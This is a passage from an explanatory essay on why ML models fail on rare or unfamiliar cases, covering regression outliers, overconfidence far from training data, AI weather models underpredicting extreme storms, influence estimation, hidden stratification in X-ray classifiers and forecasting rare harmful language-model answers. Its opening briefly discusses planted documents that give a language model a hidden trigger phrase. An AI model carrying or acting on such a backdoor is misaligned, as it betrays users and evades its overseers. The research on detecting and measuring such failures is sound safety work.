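A breakdown point, by contrast, is a share of the data. A robust method that tolerates 10% bad records can withstand 100 among 1,000 and 100,000 among a million, so an attacker must plant more bad records as the good data grows. In the language models, the number of planted documents needed hardly changed as the training data grew. Even in least squares, where a single record can ruin the fit, a bad record whose values stay the same has less influence as good records are added.

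The long-tail theory may explain why dilution didn't protect the language models. The planted documents act like a small subgroup with its own consistent pattern, and ordinary text that never contains the special phrase doesn't train the model to unlearn that pattern. The models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent, so the damage was narrower than a breakdown in regression, where the whole line can move arbitrarily far.

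## How does a trained network behave on a case unlike its training data?

A network can fail on an unusual case even when every record in its training data is correct, just as the line fitted to five ordinary houses failed on the mansion. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training records, so it gives little control over predictions for cases far from those records.

Researchers call a case out-of-distribution if it is unlike the cases in the training data, but they have no single test for this. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, discuss two. The first counts any case outside the tightest boundary without dents around the training data, like a rubber band around pins on a board. With many inputs, nearly every new case is likely to fall outside this boundary, so the test doesn't pick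 out the unusual ones. The second counts a case only if at least one of its inputs is outside that input's range in the training data.

The second test is easy to apply and would flag the mansion, but it would miss corner cases such as the small house with six bathrooms, where only the combination of inputs is unusual.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

A network that sorts cases into classes calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into percentages, which users often read as the network's confidence. With two classes, the confidence in the first comes from the same formula as the win probabilities in Chatbot Arena:

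1 / (1 + e^−gap)

where the gap is the first class's score minus the second's.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 100% as a case moves far from the training data, when ideally it would fall towards 50%. The bends in such a network divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear formula. Multiplying all of a case's inputs by a growing number t moves the case away in a fixed direction. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the case eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate as t grows. Unless the top two scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit, and confidence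 in one class approaches 100%.

The table shows this for a gap of 0.5t − 1. The last column is for a different kind of model, described below, whose gap is 4 × e^(−0.01t²).

| t | Gap in the ReLU network | Confidence of the ReLU network | Confidence of a model that fades with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 4 | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| 20 | 9 | 99.99% | 51.8% |

If all the training data lie near t = 2, the network is least certain about the cases it has the most information about. Dividing every score by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the problem farther from the training data. If we divide by 10, the confidence still reaches 98.2%, but at t = 82 instead of t = 10. Rejecting cases with low confidence doesn't help either, because the network has high confidence in cases far from the training data.

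The confident answer can still be correct under the theorem. If t stood for floor area and the classes were "cheap" and "expensive", near-certainty about an enormous house would be reasonable. But the percentage rises in the same way whether or not the pattern continues beyond the data, so a user cannot tell from the percentage whether it does.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a minimum and maximum brightness. A similar technique can still produce images that a network misclassifies with high confidence. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out another exception. Many modern networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network separately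 for each case. This keeps the scores within fixed limits, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%. It can still level off at a high value, since a gap of 9 between scores already gives 99.99%.

The model in the last column of the table is a radial basis function network. Each training record adds to the scores of nearby cases, and its contribution shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from all the records, every score is close to zero, so the model assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues give a formula for how far away a case must be for this to happen. However, such a model cannot make useful predictions about distant cases, even those that continue an obvious pattern.

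Rashid and colleagues keep the ordinary network and add an extra class for unfamiliar cases. The extra class's score depends on the squares of the network's internal features, so it eventually exceeds scores that grow linearly. In the example, suppose the second class has a score of 0, the first has 0.5t − 1 and the extra class has 0.05t² − 5. The network assigns 96% probability to the first class at t = 10, but 99.8% to the extra class at t = 20. The extra class is guaranteed to have the highest score only for cases very far from the training data. A strange combination of ordinary inputs may be close enough to that data for one of the original classes to score higher.

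### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

The theorem is about a network's confidence and gives little information about how large its errors are in practice. Weather forecasting is a good field for measuring those errors because researchers can compare every prediction with what happened and check which past events are in the training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a network can learn about the strongest hurricanes from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, which takes 20 variables describing the atmosphere worldwide and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a forecast of several days. They trained it on snapshots from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather.

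Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range in strength from Category 1 to Category 5, and lower central pressure means a stronger storm. Sun and colleagues removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they made a second training set of the same size by removing other snapshots at random and keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets each left out strong storms in only one ocean basin.

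They trained five networks on each set, with different random starting weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

| Snapshots left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random selection without strong storms | About the same as with all the data |
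| All those with strong tropical storms | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Those with strong storms in the Western Pacific | Every Western Pacific storm intensified, many to below 970 hPa |
| Those with strong storms in the North Atlantic | Every North Atlantic storm intensified, many to below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, shows the size of the error. Its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to 960 hPa, according to a later *SIAM News* article by Sun and colleagues. They made 255 forecasts with each version of the training data by starting each of the five networks from 51 slightly different estimates of the weather. With all the data, nearly every forecast had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without strong storms in training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and none had its pressure falling below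 980 hPa in five days. These forecasts therefore missed Lee's lowest pressure by at least 20 hPa and predicted a storm at least two categories too weak.

The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When a forecast began while a storm was still weak, the networks predicted some strengthening for about a day, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply as the real storm approached 988 hPa, the limit in their training data. When a forecast began after the storm had passed that limit, the networks predicted weakening. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to fail.

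The networks trained with randomly chosen snapshots removed did as well as those trained on all the data, so a smaller training set does not explain the failure. The networks trained without strong storms also matched the others on everyday weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. They predicted the paths of Category 5 storms equally well. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Only their forecasts of the Category 5 storms' strength were much worse.

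The training data covered the tropics, but it contained pressures below 988 hPa only in storms outside them. Those examples didn't help the networks, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the two kinds of storm work. In the tropics, very low pressure goes with very strong wind, while further north or south it often occurs with light wind.

Networks generalized better when strong storms from only one ocean basin were left out of training. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that all 13 Western Pacific test storms would intensify, and for 3 of them did about as well as networks trained on everything. They must have learned something from strong storms in other oceans, even though the inputs contain information about location. The transfer was incomplete, possibly because these networks had fewer strong storms to learn from. Western Pacific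 storms made up about half of the snapshots removed in the main experiment, and North Atlantic storms about 9%.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts satisfied a basic physical relation between pressure and wind in a cyclone. The forecasts didn't satisfy it near the storm's centre, but neither did those from the networks trained on all the data. Breaking the relation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, and forcing the networks to satisfy it might not fix their forecasts of unseen storms.

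The experiment is strong evidence about FourCastNet and cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to behave similarly because they learn in much the same way, but the team tested only FourCastNet, partly because training it took little compute. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a different kind of model, StormGen, which generates rainfall patterns. After the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, were removed from its training data, StormGen could still generate storms in that range. However, its instructions specified an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict one without that instruction.

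### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Forecasters use AI models trained on all the available data, so a more practical question is how these models handle weather that breaks local records. To study this, Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for every place on land outside Antarctica, in each month of the year. They then collected all the 2020 readings beyond those limits: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these readings because it affects neighbouring places at the same time.

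One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for the motion and energy of the air. Over the whole year, the AI models generally had smaller errors, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking readings, the physics-based model did better at almost every forecast range.

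The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous extreme, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. For example, a model that never forecast above the previous high of 38°C would be 1°C too low on a 39°C day and 5°C too low on a 43°C day. The actual limit was less strict than this. The pattern was similar across regions and seasons, and the models also predicted too few record-breaking events. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

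Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, offer another explanation for part of this. The three AI models each give a single forecast and learn by minimizing squared error, which makes them predict the mean of the possible outcomes. If the previous high is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 70% chance of reaching 34°C and a 30% chance of reaching 42°C, the mean is 36.4°C. A model that forecasts the mean would never predict a new high here, even if it had learned the odds perfectly. A physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so with the same odds it would predict a new high about 30% of the time.

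It is fairer to compare ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat in 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction, because many weather services apply one. The first column of results shows the improvement in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't).

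| Ensemble | Improvement over ECMWF for record-breaking heat, three days ahead | Record-breaking temperatures above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF with correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Both AI ensembles forecast the probability of record-breaking heat better than ECMWF's ensemble, corrected or not. The correction closed the gap in the last column, which means that much of ECMWF's disadvantage there came from forecasts that were too cool or too close together.

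The result depends partly on which estimate of the actual weather the researchers use. The main comparison used ECMWF's own analysis, which developers had also used to fine-tune the AI models. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for record-breaking heat three days ahead. The two data sets often disagree about when such heat occurred. ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818 record-breaking readings for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles again did better when compared against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the record-breaking station readings were above every AI forecast, while 62–63% were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

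Scoring forecasts only when an extreme event occurs also rewards a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected events by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, and the physics-based model still did better. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same three AI models over the same year, but first converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities, using what had happened after higher and lower forecasts. This corrects forecasts that are consistently too low but still rise before a heatwave. After the conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same data they used for scoring, so the result shows how much information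 the forecasts contain, but a forecaster working in real time might not be able to extract all of it.

These studies weaken the claim that AI models generally fail on record-breaking weather, and *Beyond the record* (2026), another study of AI ensembles, also challenges it. But a forecaster who treats GraphCast's single number as the expected maximum will still tend to underestimate a severe heatwave. Wessel and colleagues note that their results cover one year and one variable, and don't rule out problems with events beyond the training data.

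### Better paths, weaker winds

Recent AI forecasts of tropical cyclones show the same contrast between path and strength as the FourCastNet experiment, although the newer models had strong storms in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 whose forecast paths could be compared, FGN (which Wessel and colleagues call WeatherNext 2) gave better probabilities for the storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble. It also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. However, FGN underestimated peak winds, and ECMWF's ensemble was closer on those.

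The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025, a season with three Category 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the center's *Forecast Verification Report* that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. It also predicted intensity better than any other single model, with accuracy similar to the official forecasts at most lead times. An AI model can therefore compete with official forecasts, even on intensity, in a season with several extreme storms.

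Human forecasters still did better than the models in some of the most dangerous situations. Between 2023 and 2025, they detected a larger share of rapid intensifications. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that Google DeepMind's model was the best at predicting the path of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds tied for the strongest on record at landfall in the Atlantic. The official forecasts of Melissa's strength had smaller errors than any model's up to four days ahead. The forecasters could consult the models, so the comparison is between models alone and people using models and other evidence.

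### When a local extreme is familiar elsewhere

An event that is unprecedented in one place can be ordinary in the training data as a whole. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted it up to eight days ahead. The researchers who studied those forecasts attribute this to similar storms from other regions in the training data.

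Two studies of record-breaking weather, by Zhang and colleagues and by Wessel and colleagues, defined a record separately for each place and month. A temperature of 35°C may be unprecedented in a cool coastal town but common elsewhere, so a good forecast of it doesn't prove that a model can extrapolate beyond all its data. The main FourCastNet experiment is a more direct test of extrapolation, because it removed strong tropical storms in every region from the training data.

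Broader training data help when they include events that work in the same way as the unusual case. Training on strong Atlantic storms helped with strong Pacific ones, but training on winter storms with equally low pressure did not. More years of ordinary weather would probably help little with a type of storm that none of those years contained. Giving rare events more weight during training also works only if the data include some. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest training AI models on realistic extremes that have not yet happened, created with physics-based simulations.

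Forecasters can also combine the two kinds of model. The review that discusses Dubai also describes a study of the July 2023 floods in North China. A physics-based regional model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when it took its surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather, and up to 3 days ahead when it used a standard physics-based global model instead.

### Do broad data and step-by-step reasoning solve the problem?

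Language models train on text about an enormous range of subjects, so they should encounter far fewer questions that are completely new to them. Many can also work through a problem in steps, and a new problem may consist of familiar steps. The earlier experiment with handwritten digits gives this idea some support, although only the networks that processed each image separately could handle new combinations.

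Reasoning in steps also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to about 60%. Checking the work can catch some errors if the check doesn't repeat them.

Broad training data also has limits, since extra ordinary text did not protect language models from the planted documents described earlier. Those documents were added deliberately, so we can't infer from that result how often today's strongest models fail on rare questions that arise naturally.

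A question can also be unfamiliar even when almost all of its wording is familiar. One well-known riddle is "Which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of steel?" Changing the feathers to two kilograms leaves nearly every word the same, but the usual answer, that they weigh the same, is now wrong. A network could answer the original riddle correctly by comparing the two weights or by memorising the reply. To find out which, a tester needs to change the weights in the riddle and see whether the answers change accordingly.

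## Why are these weaknesses harder to detect in more complex models?

An analyst who fits a line to one input can plot the data, look for large residuals, and refit the line without a doubtful record. These checks become less informative or require more computation as a model gains inputs and parameters. The remaining option is to test the finished model on many cases, but such tests rarely reveal failures that happen once in 100,000 cases.

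### Residuals shrink as a model gains coefficients

The leverages in a least-squares fit are the diagonal entries of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and they add up to the number of coefficients. Moving the first X to the end of the product doesn't change the diagonal's sum, and it gives (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, which has a 1 on its diagonal for each coefficient.

With p coefficients and n records, the average leverage is p/n. A record's residual is 1 − h times its leave-one-out residual, where h is the record's leverage, so adding coefficients hides a larger part of each record's error. The table shows this for a record of average leverage, in a set of 100, that lies 10 units from the fit to the other 99.

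| Coefficients | Average leverage | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

With 100 coefficients, the average leverage is 1. No leverage can exceed 1, so every record has a leverage of exactly 1 and a residual of zero, as with the polynomial that passed through all six records. Cook's distance is then undefined.

Leverage in this strict sense applies only to linear models, but a network that fits all its training records has the same problem, because its training errors are near zero for good and bad records alike. A penalty on large weights helps somewhat. In linear regression, it makes the leverages sum to less than the number of coefficients, so bad records keep part of their residuals.

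A better check is to predict each record with a model that did not train on it. A developer can split the data into ten parts, train ten networks that each leave out one part, and measure each network's errors on the part it left out. This requires ten training runs, which is practical for a small network but not for a large language model. Masking can still hide a bad record that has a near-copy in another part of the data.

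### Distance is a weaker guide in many dimensions

Nobody can plot 10,000 inputs at once, so software has to measure how far each record is from the rest. Suppose the inputs are unrelated and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A record's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 10,000 squared deviations that average 1, so it is close to 10,000 and the distance is close to 100. Nearly every record lies between 98 and 102 units from the centre, and none is near the middle.

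In a model with 10,000 inputs, an error that moves one input to 10 standard deviations from its mean raises the record's distance from the centre of the data only from about 100 to about 100.5, which is well within the normal range. With two inputs, the same error would put the record about 10 units from the centre, while an ordinary record is typically 1.3 units away.

Checking each input separately would catch that error but not a strange combination of ordinary values, and 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs.

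The values within a real input are usually related. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, for example, so distances between photographs vary more than this calculation suggests. Engineers also often measure distance between a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), such methods find stark outliers but have difficulty detecting subtle differences in how a machine took an image. These differences can reduce accuracy without triggering an alarm. The paper also says that training makes a network's features insensitive to details that seem irrelevant to its task. Two images that differ only in such a detail can therefore have almost identical features, which makes the difference hard to detect by comparing them.

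### Influence is expensive to calculate

For a least-squares line, one short formula gives the exact effect of removing a record. For a neural network, the direct method is to train it again without the record, and checking 50,000 records this way takes 50,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining:

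change in weights ≈ H⁻¹g/n

Here g is the gradient of the record's loss, which measures how much that loss changes as each weight changes. H is a table of the loss's curvature, with one row and one column for every weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that the memory needed for H grows with the square of the number of weights, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube. H has four entries for a line with two coefficients and a trillion for a network with a million weights. Inverting the larger table would take roughly 10¹⁸ operations, so programs approximate the inverse.

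The estimates can be poor even when the program inverts H exactly. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that influence functions often significantly underestimate the effect of removing records when a model has many inputs, even in simple models whose loss has a single lowest point. In least squares, this happens because the estimate omits the division by 1 − h, so at a leverage of 0.5 it is only half the true effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins also analyse the Newton step, a more accurate method that recalculates the curvature after the removal. It is exact for least squares but requires a new calculation for every set of records.

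Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, reported that the estimates get worse as networks grow. They trained small networks on the Iris data, four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species, and compared the estimated effects of removing individual flowers with the actual effects after retraining. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means that both put the flowers in the same order of importance, was 0.82 with 8 nodes in the network's inner layer and 0.56 with 50. In another test, the correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it.

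*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano et al., 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of size. The paper also questioned how researchers test the estimates. In one of its examples, the rank correlation was 0.85 even though the estimated effects differed greatly from the real ones. To save time, researchers usually continue training the finished network without the record instead of starting again. In a larger network, the loss jumped during this extra training, which suggests that the network was moving to a different solution. If so, the measured change reflects more than the missing record.

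These criticisms undermine the fall from 0.82 to 0.56 as evidence about the effect of network size, but they don't show that the estimates work in large networks. Epifano and colleagues themselves found that the correlation dropped sharply in larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They couldn't tell how much of the drop came from the estimates and how much from the test.

### Newer methods are accurate but costly

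These weaknesses are harder to detect partly because training is random. Two networks trained on the same data can differ because they started with different weights or processed the records in a different order, and this difference can be larger than the effect of removing one record. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes all the random choices so that only the data can change the result. It then works backwards through every step of training to calculate how counting each record slightly less would have changed one prediction.

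To test MAGIC, researchers removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared its actual loss on a test case with the loss MAGIC had predicted. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97 when they removed part of the data from a late stage of training, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

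Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further prediction takes the same amount again. The method also requires a training process in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so developers may have to modify their usual process. MAGIC's estimates get worse as a larger share of the data is removed.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by running the backward calculation, which they call a replay, on combinations of predictions. Their method, SPELL, then estimates how much each record influences each individual prediction. The table shows the average rank correlations for 500 predictions after the researchers removed 1% of the data. The language model had 92 million parameters, and they studied only its final stage of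 training, on short stories.

| Method | Replays | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

SPELL makes better use of a small number of replays than random combinations do, but cutting that number by 80% still loses about half of the correlation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead improves the older influence functions with a method called ASTRA, which approximates the inverse of H more accurately. ASTRA reached a correlation of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the estimates from several trained networks often raised it to 0.6. It took hundreds of extra calculation steps, compared with the thousands that some earlier methods need.

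These tests removed random groups of records, so they don't show how well the methods measure one extreme outlier. MAGIC calculates the initial rate of change exactly but still assumes the rate stays constant as a record's weight falls to zero. In the six-record regression, the same assumption hid almost all of the bad record's effect.

There is less evidence about the main stage of a language model's training, when it processes most of its text. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of this stage did not check whether the texts with high influence scores had the property being studied. A text might score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

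A developer who wants to explain one harmful prediction from a medium-sized network can get a good estimate with a few training runs. Routinely checking thousands of predictions still takes a lot of computation, and the main training of a large language model takes too much to repeat even once for this purpose.

### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure?

Testing a finished model avoids the need to trace its errors to particular records. However, a perfect score on a small test says little about rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of cases, the probability that it passes n independent tests is

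(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

After n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is about e⁻ᵖⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, because e⁻³ is 0.0498, and it is lower when p is higher.

At 95% confidence, 1,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 330. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the tester needs about 470,000 tests to rule out the same rate.

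The requirement is stricter for a small group. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual anatomy. A test on 300,000 patients includes about 300 of them, so even if the test finds no failures, it shows only that the failure rate in this group is below about 1%. The rule also applies only if the test cases are independent and resemble those the model will be used on. Ten scans of the same patient provide much less information than scans of ten patients. More tests on everyday weather would not have revealed the networks' failures on strong hurricanes.

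### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Average scores can also hide failures that are common within one group. If a group makes up 1% of cases, a model can get every one of them wrong and still be right 99% of the time overall.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a serious example from a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A network was used to detect 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

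They then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present and measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing therefore gives 0.5. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients doctors had already treated. A detector needs to find the untreated patients, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. They were a minority in the test data but would be the normal case for a hospital using the detector to make new diagnoses.

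The difference in AUC doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, but *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence. Earlier studies had found that collapsed-lung detectors performed differently for men and women, and drains were also more common in one sex than the other. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that reliance on drains caused a large part of the original difference.

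The exact scores are less certain than the pattern because the labels in this X-ray collection may be wrong. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that software extracted them from written reports and nobody verified them image by image. The paper tested newer models that process both images and text, and found that good average accuracy still hid failures on particular diagnoses. To guard against wrong labels, it repeated the main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

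Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a smaller problem in a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. The test set contained 38 subtle fractures, so the detector missed about four. With so few images, the true miss rate for subtle fractures could plausibly be from 3% to 25%.

A hospital can compare results by age or sex because it records them, but it may have no record of drains or subtle fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find hidden groups automatically by clustering the X-rays according to the network's internal features. Drains were present in 17% of the collapsed lung cases in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few, which would have given a radiologist a strong clue. The same method found no useful separation in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

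### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Even a fair test may not show which of several models will handle rare cases well. In the invented town, the straight line fitted to ordinary sales and the bent price formula predict the same price for every house up to 200 m². If one house in 1,000 is larger than that, a random test set of 500 houses has a 61% chance of containing no such houses. In that case, the two models get the same score, even though they predict different prices for larger houses.

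A training process is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that such models gave different results in stress tests, which deliberately present unusual conditions, and argued that developers should use these tests to decide whether a model is credible. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) explains that changing only the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices, can be enough to cause such differences.

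A hospital could compare several models to find groups of patients on whom they disagree. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) shows how much the result depends on which models are compared. Two models differed noticeably on 5.7% of patient groups, but with five models, at least one pair differed on 42.4%. Some increase is inevitable because five models form ten pairs, and not all five were equally accurate. Rankings of the groups by apparent vulnerability also had almost no correlation (0.03) between two parts of the data, so a hospital that investigated only the top-ranked groups could easily overlook the ones with real problems.

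### Forecasting failures before they happen

The rule of three uses only the number of passes and failures. With a language model, a developer can also measure how close each answer came to failing. These models choose their words at random according to calculated probabilities, so a question that gets a safe answer today might have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures. They measure the probability of a harmful answer for each question in a small test and take the ten highest. They then convert each probability p into a score:

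score = −log(−log p)

The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of questions, so Jones and colleagues fit a line by least squares and extend it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight line means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

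Jones and colleagues tested this on AI-generated questions about how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

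A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean test alone would give no estimate. The method's main weakness is that, as in regression, one unusual question among the ten can tilt the line. The method also assumes that future questions will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and note that people who want harmful answers may adapt their questions to the model.

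The straight-line forecast isn't always accurate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied it to toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. The paper proposes extra training to make a model's worst failures easier to forecast, and this worked with little or no loss of safety or performance.

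Other methods make the failure more common and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, samples its answers, and weights each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a particular question. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need 30,000 answers without a failure just to show that the probability was below that level.

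*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method divides a rare event into stages. If one in ten cases passes each stage, the probability of passing six stages is one in a million, yet the computer needs only a modest number of samples at each stage. The method searches among the model's internal numbers instead of texts, so its accuracy depends on having a good description of which internal numbers are realistic.

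The method was tested on models with at most four layers and on a very simple event, the choice of a particular next word. It was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. For a safety check, a forecast that is somewhat too high may be preferable to one that is as likely to be too low as too high.

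### Is complexity itself to blame?

Several of these problems also affect simple models. Residuals vanish in ordinary linear regression when there are as many coefficients as records. Distance becomes less useful when there are many inputs, whatever the model. The rule of three applies to both networks and simple formulas.

A more complex model may also be more reliable. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that when a larger model was more accurate, equally good versions of it gave conflicting predictions for fewer patients.

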